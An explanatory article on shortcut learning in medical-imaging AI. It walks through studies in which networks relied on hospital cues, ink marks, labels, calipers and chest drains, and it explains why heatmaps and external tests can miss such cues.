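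The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on its internal test and 0.815 in Indiana (p = 0.001). But within each hospital, it was no better than the network trained on that hospital alone, so its advantage came from comparing patients across the two hospitals.

The formula's three kinds of pair show how this works. Suppose that a network ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and sorts the images within each hospital as well as this network did. About 73.1% of pairs have the pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the other image at NIH, and it gets all of these right. Another 18.4% are both from Mount Sinai and 6.8% both from NIH. Its AUC would be

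0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

which is almost exactly what Zech and colleagues observed.

Some of the success across hospitals may be legitimate. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the combined test, although it could not have learned that NIH images rarely show pneumonia. It may have responded to how sick the Mount Sinai patients were, or to signs of a portable machine. Training on images from both hospitals raised the score further.

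The fall to 0.815 is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. The network did at least as well in Indiana as within either of its own hospitals, and better than the other two networks did there. The Indiana test no longer included easy pairs of images from different hospitals. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

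Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as different patients or labelling. The networks trained on images from a single hospital also did significantly worse at the other large hospital, even though they could not have learned to use differences between hospitals from those images.

### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues therefore varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The third column of the table gives the formula's result for each set.

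| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's internal AUC | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the internal test. This is stronger evidence that they relied on recognising the hospital than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because the hospitals, the number of patients and the overall prevalence stayed the same. Differences in equipment or labelling between New York and Indiana can't explain the rise in the internal score.

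Having more examples of what pneumonia looked like at one hospital could not have raised the AUC to 0.899. The most unbalanced sets did take nearly all their pneumonia cases from one hospital, but the network trained on all of Mount Sinai's training images had many more cases and reached only 0.802 on new patients from that hospital.

The results in Indiana are less certain. All five networks were tested on the same images, and those trained on less balanced sets did worse, as expected if they had relied on cues to the hospital. But the confidence intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set, 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score), and training on pneumonia cases from only one hospital could make a network worse elsewhere even if it did not rely on hospital cues.

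Balancing disease prevalence across hospitals before training does not always solve the problem. *When More is Less* (2023) found, using X-rays from four hospitals, that adding a second hospital's images sometimes made a network worse because it created a link between hospital and disease. Discarding images until the prevalence matched did not reliably help in those cases. The network trained on balanced data was sometimes less accurate for the worst-served group of patients than one trained on the original data from one or two hospitals.

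### Where the hospital shows in the image

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital system an image came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The images therefore contain cues to their source, and the experiment with prevalence shows that pneumonia networks use them.

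They then made activation maps, which divide the image into a grid of 49 regions and show how strongly the network's response in each region indicates a particular hospital. The strongest responses were often at a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and each hospital has its own style of token. But in 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty, so the network could probably still identify the hospital if the token were covered. That average may overstate how widely the cue is spread, because each region's response also draws on the surrounding image, and one token could affect several regions.

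In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to tell which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They first converted all the images to the same size and file format. Their best network was right 99.3% of the time on images cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out, 99.0% when only the heart and lungs remained, and 88.6% on drawings that showed only the outlines of the organs. Grain and contrast can't explain the result on outlines, so the collections must also differ in the shape or position of the patients' organs. Tissue slides also contain cues that identify the hospital they came from.

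Training on images from a single hospital does not remove the problem, since departments also differ. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

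A cue that is easy to recognise may still be of little use for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images, but 93% of the images came from the wards. By the formula, predicting pneumonia from the department alone gives an AUC of about 0.51. Whether an image came from Mount Sinai or NIH would be a much more useful cue.

Developers can try to train a network not to encode which hospital an X-ray came from, as Yala and colleagues did with the mammography machine. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests this on pneumonia with three collections of X-rays. Training on unlabelled images from two collections raised the AUC on the third by about 0.095. Penalising the network for encoding the source made it harder for a classifier to identify the source from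 the network's features, but improved the diagnosis only in some cases.

### COVID-19 detectors with one source for each answer

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of infected patients were available, so developers often took these from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. In that case, p is 1 and q is 0 in the formula, so a program that recognises only the collection gets an AUC of 1.

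DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington audited this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They trained networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly taken from scientific papers and websites, and on X-rays of uninfected patients from the NIH collection. They also built a second dataset entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with infected patients from several hospitals during the pandemic and uninfected patients from an earlier collection at one hospital.

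Janizek calls this situation "worst-case confounding" in an account by the university's Allen School of computer science. Methods that weaken a link between source and disease need some exceptions to learn from, such as infected patients from the NIH, but there were none here.

Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half their performance on the Spanish images. (This presumably means half the margin over chance, since halving an AUC near 1 would leave only guessing.) Networks trained on the Spanish dataset had a similar drop on images from the first, so taking all the training images from one region did not prevent the problem.

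DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks generalised no better. Counting Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray did not help either, so the networks did not fail merely because many infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

They also tested cues by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a millionfold for the uninfected one. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where infected patients' shoulders usually appeared, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping or inserting random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network could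 respond to such cues but not how often the cues determined its answer.

The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. It changed the side markers and the edges of the image, but it also made the lungs hazier in the first case and clearer in the second, consistent with the haziness that COVID-19 causes.

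### Why passing an external test is not enough

The COVID-19 networks failed their external test, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that a network could pass one and still rely on shortcuts, because some cues recur across hospitals. For example, technicians usually X-ray a standing patient from behind, but often X-ray a very ill patient from the front. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise the direction of the X-ray, or the patient's sex, were also accurate on images from new hospitals.

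Suppose a new hospital takes front-entry X-rays of 60% of its COVID-19 patients and 30% of its other patients. A program that recognises only the beam's direction would have an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.65. An evaluator might take that score as evidence that the program had learned something about the lungs. In the Allen School's account, DeGrave gives another example, in which a network might judge that a patient is elderly and infer a higher risk of COVID-19. That inference may be correct on average, but it would mislead a doctor who reads the result as a finding in the lungs.

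DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared on external images, and they attribute some of the rest to cues that also appear in those images, such as the patient's position. They did not measure how much of the external performance depended on those cues, so the share that came from real signs is unknown.

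At least one of the models they criticised, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals. According to the Allen School, it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

### Testing a dataset before training on it

An audit like this requires a trained network. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to look for a suspected cue in the data before training. They concentrated on contrast and sharpness, which vary between machines and can't be removed by cropping.

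The researchers took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, divided them at random into two groups, and changed the contrast of the images in one group. They then trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because the groups did not differ in disease, the network could succeed only by learning contrast. They trained a second network the same way, changing sharpness instead of contrast, and called both networks "shortcut detectives".

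Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Michigan. The infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months, so the contrast and sharpness of their images should not have differed. In the first test, a detective should therefore have an AUC near 0.5, which also checks that it does not register the haziness of infected lungs as a change in contrast. In the second test, the researchers deliberately altered the images of one group, and the detectives separated the groups perfectly, as they should.

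The first two columns below show how well the detectors separated infected from uninfected patients in several collections. The last two show how well networks trained to diagnose COVID-19 performed on new images. COVIDx is a public collection from the COVID-Net developers.

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Diagnosis, trained on COVIDx | Diagnosis, trained on Henry Ford |
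|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | not reported | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

At other hospitals, the network with the perfect internal score did much worse than the other network. A developer who had run the detectives on COVIDx first would have had good reason to distrust that score.

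DeGrave and colleagues had also used BIMCV, the Spanish collection that passes here, and found that their networks learned shortcuts from it. DeGrave's team combined its infected patients with uninfected patients from an older collection, while Zhang and colleagues took both groups from BIMCV. An image collection that is safe for one comparison may therefore be unsafe for another, because whether a shortcut exists depends on how researchers combine the images.

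The detectives can find only cues that somebody has already suspected, and finding a cue in the data does not mean that a diagnostic network will use it. COVIDx may contain many other differences between infected and uninfected patients, so contrast and sharpness may not be the main reason the network trained on it failed. Equalising both and training again would have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues left such remedies to later work.

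### Current models at new hospitals

Recent chest X-ray models often rank patients about as well at new hospitals as at their own. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH collection. The better network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, over the eight findings both hospitals had labelled. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, over ten findings.

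The rise is probably due to better labels, since five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Neither a rise nor a fall proves whether a network used a shortcut. But the network could not have used the direction of the X-ray as a shortcut to rank patients in Hanoi, because all the X-rays there entered the patient from behind.

Two other studies had similar results. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that a system developed in Thailand had an average AUC of 0.994 at its home hospital and 0.970 at 13 others. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, compared three ways of training a network on everyday images before it learned from a Boston hospital's X-rays. The method that worked best on the Boston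 X-rays with larger images also worked best on two other American collections. However, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports poor transfer between public collections.

Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on images from one hospital, so the networks could not have learned that one hospital has more disease than another. The networks' good results therefore do not show that current networks would not use the cue Zech and colleagues found. Testing that would require training on images from several hospitals with very different rates of disease.

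A model that still ranks patients well at a new hospital may need a different cut-off for calling an image abnormal. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' better network ranked patients with fluid in the lungs fairly well (AUC 0.83), but at the cut-off chosen on NIH images it detected only about one of the 121 cases. This can happen if all the scores are lower at the new hospital, because a uniform shift doesn't change their order. The Thai system had an AUC of 0.983 for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, at the new hospitals, but its sensitivity was only 67%, though this was based on just 118 cases. Hospitals can often correct such errors by choosing a new cut-off using their own patients' images.

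A heatmap shows which regions of an image most affected the network's answer, but one centred on the lungs is poor evidence that an individual diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues found that the share of the heatmap falling on the chest was about the same for correct and false alarms. They then built an error detector from the network's own confidence and calibrated it on NIH images. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011 at any hospital. Recalibrating the detector on a new hospital's labelled images helped somewhat with missed findings, by up to 0.052, but not with false alarms. Heatmaps can still be useful for audits. DeGrave and colleagues used them across many images to find suspicious features, which they then tested by editing the images.

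A model can also perform well on average at a new hospital but fail for some patients. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a 2026 news article, describes researchers who trained thousands of models and compared how they ranked at two hospitals. Some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second. The researchers found these patients by searching for cases where the ranking reversed, so the 75% figure does not come from a random sample. They excluded images that were simply hard to classify, but a reversal alone does not show which cue caused it.

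Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, grouped patients by how likely they were, before the X-ray, to have a disease. Models tended to have lower AUCs among the patients at higher risk. An AUC calculated over all patients includes many comparisons between a high-risk patient with the disease and a low-risk patient without it. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising who is at risk, much as Zech and colleagues' network could by recognising Mount Sinai.

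## Ink marks, side letters and calipers in medical images

A hospital leaves traces all over an X-ray, so an evaluator can't remove them without changing the rest of the image. A visible mark suits an intervention test better because an evaluator can add or erase it.

### Surgical ink around moles

Dermatologists often draw on the skin with violet ink next to a mole they plan to remove. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, and also cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network flagged,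 and specificity is the share of harmless moles it cleared.

| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same in each row, so the ink must have caused nearly all of the 41 extra false alarms.

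The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, which mostly preserved their order. But in a clinic, only some growths have ink. Under the standard bell-curve model, the average scores of moles and melanomas without ink are 2.64 standard deviations apart, and the drop in specificity corresponds to ink raising a mole's score by 1.10 standard deviations. If every mole had ink and no melanoma did, the gap would shrink to 1.54 and the AUC to about 0.86. If only the melanomas had ink, the AUC would be about 0.996. Testing the network on an archive in which dermatologists had inked mainly the melanomas would therefore make it look more accurate than it is.

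Cropped pictures gave fewer false alarms than pictures that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have removed other distractions or made the mole fill more of the frame. Comparing the first two rows is therefore a better test of the ink's effect.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because melanomas in its training pictures had ink more often. The network may instead have mistaken violet ink for the bluish areas inside a growth that are a recognised warning sign of melanoma. In that case, the ink would be a source of error but not a shortcut cue, since it need not have been associated with melanoma in the training data.

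In 2021 Winkler, Sies and Fink reported a similar test with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture. Four of the bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. Two of them also lowered the network's AUC from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520, the latter barely better than chance.

### Letters on bone X-rays

An X-ray of an arm usually includes a letter for left or right, and sometimes a label identifying the person who took it. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a 2021 study of these labels by the radiologist Paul Yi and collaborators. They used 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to train three networks to recognise abnormal images. The network trained on the original images had an AUC of 0.844, and the one trained on images with a black box over each label had 0.857 (p = 0.02 for the difference). The third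 network was given only the labels and still had an AUC of 0.638.

A radiologist then inspected heatmaps for 500 test images. The network trained on the original images emphasised the labels in 89% of them, while the one trained on images with the labels covered emphasised bones and other anatomy in 91%.

The first network must have got most of its information from the anatomy, even though the heatmaps emphasized the labels more. Its AUC was 0.844, while a network that relied mainly on the labels should have scored close to 0.638. It is therefore very unlikely that the first network based 89% of its answers on the labels.

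Yi's team compared the original network with a new one trained on images with the labels covered, and found that networks learn slightly better without the labels. This comparison does not measure how often the original network would have changed its answer if a label had disappeared, which they could have tested by showing it the covered images. DeGrave and colleagues ran that kind of test when they swapped the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

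### Calipers on ultrasound images

To measure a fetus, a sonographer freezes the ultrasound picture, places calipers (small electronic crosses) on it and adds text. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, trained a network to sort such pictures into head, abdomen, thigh bone or other. All its training pictures had calipers and text. The network correctly sorted 97.0% of new pictures with these marks but only 85.6% of pictures without them.

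The marked and unmarked sets contained different pictures, however, and the unmarked ones were of lower quality because sonographers mark the pictures they intend to use. To measure the marks' effect, the researchers erased them from the training pictures and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. With one of the best methods, a network trained on the cleaned pictures scored 96.7% on the marked set and 93.8% on the unmarked set. The gap shrank from 11.4 points to 2.9, so about three quarters of it came from training with the marks, and picture quality may explain the rest.

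Cleaning the training pictures did not help on 9,056 unmarked pictures from another country. Accuracy there was 80.5% before cleaning and between 79.2% and 80.8% afterward, depending on the method. The foreign collection included earlier stages of pregnancy and probably a different mix of "other" pictures. The calipers apparently had little to do with the fall from 97.0% to 80.5%, though an evaluator who knew about them might have blamed them.

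Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that calipers and text also affect networks that outline organs, even though a caption doesn't show where an organ's edges are. They measured how well a network's outline matched a doctor's using the Dice score, which is twice the area the outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, given here as a percentage, so a perfect match scores 100. Erasing the marks from the test pictures lowered the score from 77.0 to 70.9 for the head and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix. The falls for the abdomen and thigh bone were smaller.

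Erasing marks can leave smudges, which might themselves cause a network to make errors. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using 110 recordings in which a sonographer froze the image and then added the marks. The underlying ultrasound image stays the same, so any change in the outline comes from the marks. The table shows how closely the outlines from before and after marking matched.

| Dice score, before against after marking | Head | Abdomen | Thigh bone | Cervix |
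|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on marked pictures | 89.1 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 |
| Network trained on cleaned pictures | 98.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 97.0 |

The recordings measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a network that drew the same wrong outline twice would score 100. Still, they are a very clean intervention test because the sonographers made the change in their ordinary work. They also match a practical need, since software that highlights organs during a live scan has to work before anyone has placed the calipers.

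### Whether newer models respond to marks

The experiments on ink, letters and calipers used networks built for a single task, and the ink study dates from 2018. Many developers now use large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) added blue and purple dots to computer-generated pictures of skin and gave the pictures to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The dots raised the probability the model gave to the answer "malignant".

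With darker skin, the dots affected the model's answers whether or not the prompt included example pictures with answers, but with lighter skin they did so only when it included none. An audit that uses one prompt may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves with another.

Janizek and colleagues' result shows that the old problem can occur in a newer kind of model. But OpenFlamingo is far weaker than the leading commercial models, and they did not report the ink test on those, so the result leaves open whether the best models have the problem. Their method for finding the cue requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can add dots to a picture and compare the answers.

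Marks also remain common in training data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses annotations of 260 rulers and 184 sticking plasters in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin pictures. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that researchers are still mapping the hairs and rulers in that collection, using software whose output people correct by hand.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They kept the model fixed and trained a new last layer to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The hospital used two makes of machine, Philips and IDC, and the IDC images have an "R" in the corner. In the test set, 78 of the 82 pneumothorax cases were on Philips images, while the images without pneumothorax were split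 about evenly between the two makes.

The AUC was 0.875 overall but only 0.801 among Philips images and 0.852 among IDC images. Counting pairs as for Mount Sinai and the NIH shows that the model must have ranked between 94% and 99% of pairs correctly when the collapsed lung was on a Philips image and the other image came from IDC, compared with 80% when both were Philips images. Some difference between the two sets of images evidently helped the model, possibly the "R", the machines' grain or how sick the patients were.

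Pedersen and colleagues tried to answer this by checking how deep in the model it becomes confident, because earlier work with artificial cues had found that diffuse cues act in early layers and localised ones in later layers. The pattern looked more like that of a diffuse cue, but they considered it inconclusive because there were only four collapsed lungs on IDC images. It would be simpler to cover the "R" and run the test again.

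### How a heatmap is made

Evaluators often use heatmaps to search for cues like these. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Winkler and colleagues made heatmaps of this type and found that they highlighted the ink.

Grad-CAM, a more common method, works with a late layer of the network. By that stage the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with many channels that each respond to a different pattern. The method has three steps:

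1. For each channel k, average the gradient of the score over the whole grid. This gives a weight, α_k, which is high if more of that pattern would raise the score.
2. At each grid position, multiply each channel's response, A_k, by its weight and add up the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

In symbols, the heat at a position is

L(position) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(position))

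A typical input image has about 50,000 pixels, but a 7-by-7 map has only 49 values, so the map's smooth, precise look comes from enlarging it.

Evaluators usually infer that a network has learned to recognise the disease if the heatmap highlights a tumour, and that it has learned a shortcut if the heatmap highlights a side letter. Both inferences assume that the network's answer depends mostly on the hottest area.

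### Cues that heatmaps miss

A small example shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose that an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them in a lesion, and that a program calculates

score = 10 × (average brightness of the image) + 1 × (average brightness of the lesion)

A pixel outside the lesion has a gradient of 10/10,000, or 0.001. A pixel inside it has a gradient of 0.001 + 1/100, or 0.011. The lesion is eleven times as hot as the rest of the heat map, so an evaluator would say that the program is relying on the lesion. But brightening the whole image by 0.1, as a different scanner might, raises the score by 1.1, while brightening only the lesion by 0.1 raises it by 0.11. The program depends mostly on overall brightness, which creates no hot spot because its influence is spread over every pixel.

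Janizek and colleagues make the same point about brightness, and their skin experiments are a more realistic case. They used a second model to score pictures against thousands of English words. For each word, they found the direction in the audited model's internal representation that best predicted the word's score, and measured how much a small step in that direction changed the probability of "malignant". In OpenFlamingo-4B, steps in the directions for words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered this probability. The researchers then generated pictures of faces, necks and scalps, and the model gave these a lower probability of malignancy than pictures of plain skin. A heatmap probably wouldn't reveal this, because the body part isn't in any one place in the picture.

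The word method does not require anyone to suspect the cue in advance, but a person still has to interpret the result. The model's response to ink first appeared under the words "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin), and only the pictures that scored highest for those words showed that ink was involved. The method also failed on artificial images when the cue was an object's position, a kind of cue that heatmaps show well.

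Some cues come from how a network processes a picture rather than from the picture itself. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline skin growths, which photographers usually place in the centre. Such networks commonly add a border of zeros around the picture, which lets them detect where the edge is. The network learned to treat areas near the edge as background, and it failed on growths there. A map drawn over the picture can't show that border, which lies outside the picture. Training on randomly cropped pictures solved the problem.

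To test how well an audit detects shortcuts, researchers need networks whose use of a cue they already know. *ICON decomposition* describes a test that inserts an artificial mark into the training pictures at different rates. A network trained without the mark cannot have learned to use it, so the audit should give the mark no importance. This is reasonable for learned shortcuts, but a network can still respond to a mark that was absent from its training pictures. For example, it might classify ink as a bluish growth.

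*CAMEO* (2026) warns that heatmaps are least reliable on images that the model gets wrong, which is where an evaluator most needs them. This is consistent with Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray results, in which heatmaps fell on the chest about equally for correct and false alarms.

### Comparing the heatmaps of three networks

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a method called OSCAR that compares heatmaps across a whole test set. It checks for one suspected attribute at a time. In one experiment, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert images and the suspected attribute was the patient's sex. The researchers chose 10,000 training images so that in 99.5% of them the patient was either a woman with fluid or a man without it. They then audited the resulting network as follows:

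1. Train a baseline network to detect fluid on images where sex and fluid are unrelated, and another network to predict sex.
2. Make a heatmap of every test image for each of the three networks.
3. Divide the images into the same set of regions, average the heat in each region, and rank the regions from hottest to coolest.
4. For each network, take the median rank of each region over all the test images. This gives one list of ranks per network.
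5. Measure how well the audited network's list agrees with the sex network's list, beyond what both have in common with the baseline's list.

The last step is necessary because all three networks may concentrate on the chest. It uses a partial correlation. Let r_AS be the correlation between the audited network's list and the sex network's, and let r_AB and r_SB be the correlations of those two lists with the baseline's. Then

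partial correlation = (r_AS − r_AB r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Suppose r_AB is 0.8 and r_SB is 0.7. If r_AS is 0.56, the result is zero, because the baseline accounts for all of the agreement. If r_AS is 0.9, the result is 0.79, and the audited network shares something with the sex network that the baseline lacks. OSCAR also calculates how much each region contributes to this result and maps the contributions.

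On the chest X-rays, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 in a similar experiment with sex and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. These high values are unsurprising because a network trained on labels that match sex in 99.5% of images has almost the same task as the sex network. Better evidence comes from the chest X-rays, where the correlation fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions in training to 40%.

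OSCAR distinguished networks that use sex from those that only encode it. For one design, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the audited network with an AUC of 0.924, and from the baseline with 0.909. An evaluator could not have identified the network with the problem from that small difference, but could have done so from accuracy by group. Across the two rare groups (men with fluid and women without it) and the two common ones, the audited network's lowest accuracy was only 26%. OSCAR's main addition is therefore its map of where the cue lies.

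That map is less convincing for X-rays than for photographs. When a network had learned to predict blond hair from gender in photographs of faces, the map highlighted the lower face, and reducing the influence of the highlighted regions raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays the highlighted regions were scattered, and the same method changed the worst group's accuracy from 26% to 30% in one design and from 35% to 33% in the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that the signs of sex are spread over the image, perhaps partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and that fluid has no fixed position. The signs of sex and disease may then overlap, which would make reducing the influence of any region unsafe. The map could also be inaccurate.

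OSCAR would not discover an unknown cue, because somebody has to suspect the attribute and label every image for it. It also needs images that line up, as chest X-rays roughly do, so a side letter that moves from corner to corner would be harder to catch. Its significance tests shuffle regions as though they were independent, but neighbouring regions of an enlarged 7-by-7 map are far from it, so the p-values are probably too small.

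### Heat outside the lesion and heat on it

Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, examined a vision transformer that classified breast ultrasound images accurately. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and builds a summary of them, which it uses to classify the image. The researchers compared this summary with the model's final representation of each patch and found that the patches most similar to the summary could lie outside the lesion. They call this "spatial collapse" and treat it as a form of shortcut learning.

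The location alone doesn't support that conclusion. Radiologists do slightly better than chance on mammogram patches without a lesion, so the surrounding tissue may contain real evidence. It may also contain grain from the scanner, and the heatmap would highlight the same place in either case.

Transformers pose a further problem because they pass information between patches at every layer, so by the end a background patch can hold information that came from the lesion. Bai and colleagues cite work on everyday photographs in which transformers stored a summary of the whole picture in irrelevant patches. To find out where the information came from, an evaluator has to change the image, for example by covering the lesion and then, separately, everything else. Other researchers have done this with models that answer questions about X-rays. If the answer stays the same when the lesion is covered,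 an evaluator can attribute it to the surrounding tissue only if the diseased and healthy images came from the same machines.

A heat map that highlights the lesion does not prove that the network has read it correctly either. As Janizek and colleagues point out, a map shows which object mattered but not which of its properties. The map could look the same whether the network responded to a mole's irregular border or just to its size.

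Sonographers place calipers directly on the organ they are measuring, so a coarse heatmap centred on the fetal head would look reassuring whether the network had recognised the skull or the caliper crosses at its edges. In Lin and colleagues' frozen recordings, the outline changed when the crosses appeared.

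## Testing pneumothorax and hip-fracture detectors where cue and disease separate

An evaluator can erase a caliper cross or cover a side letter, but a chest drain is harder to remove because it crosses the part of the X-ray where a collapsed lung would show. Some cues, such as the image quality of the scanner a hospital uses for emergencies, aren't objects that can be erased. For cues like these, evaluators usually leave the images unaltered and look for patients who have only the cue or only the disease.

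To find a pneumothorax on an X-ray, a radiologist looks for the thin line of the collapsed lung's edge and an empty area beyond it. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* explains that some forms get steadily worse and, without treatment, end in respiratory failure and circulatory collapse. If the X-ray shows a drain, a doctor has already diagnosed the pneumothorax and begun to treat it, so software that detects it at that point adds little.

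### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a copy of the CheXNet network, trained on the NIH collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the researchers scored the two groups separately. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated.

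A small example shows how much an average like this can hide. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 patients with pneumothorax, of whom 800 have drains, and that a developer is choosing between two detectors:

| Detector | Finds, of 800 with drains | Finds, of 200 without drains | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies partly on the drain | 760 (95%) | 100 (50%) | 86% |
| Ignores the drain | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 80% |

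The detector that relies on the drain has the better overall score, but it misses 100 of the 200 untreated patients, while the other misses 40. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the first detector's sensitivity would be 50%.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network used the drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the untreated ones might be harder to see. Subtlety alone could explain a similar gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in a hip-fracture network from Adelaide, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

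Their pneumothorax figures are also slightly inconsistent. If both groups had been compared with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but they report 0.87. They may have used different comparison images for each group, which would make the exact size of the gap between the groups uncertain.

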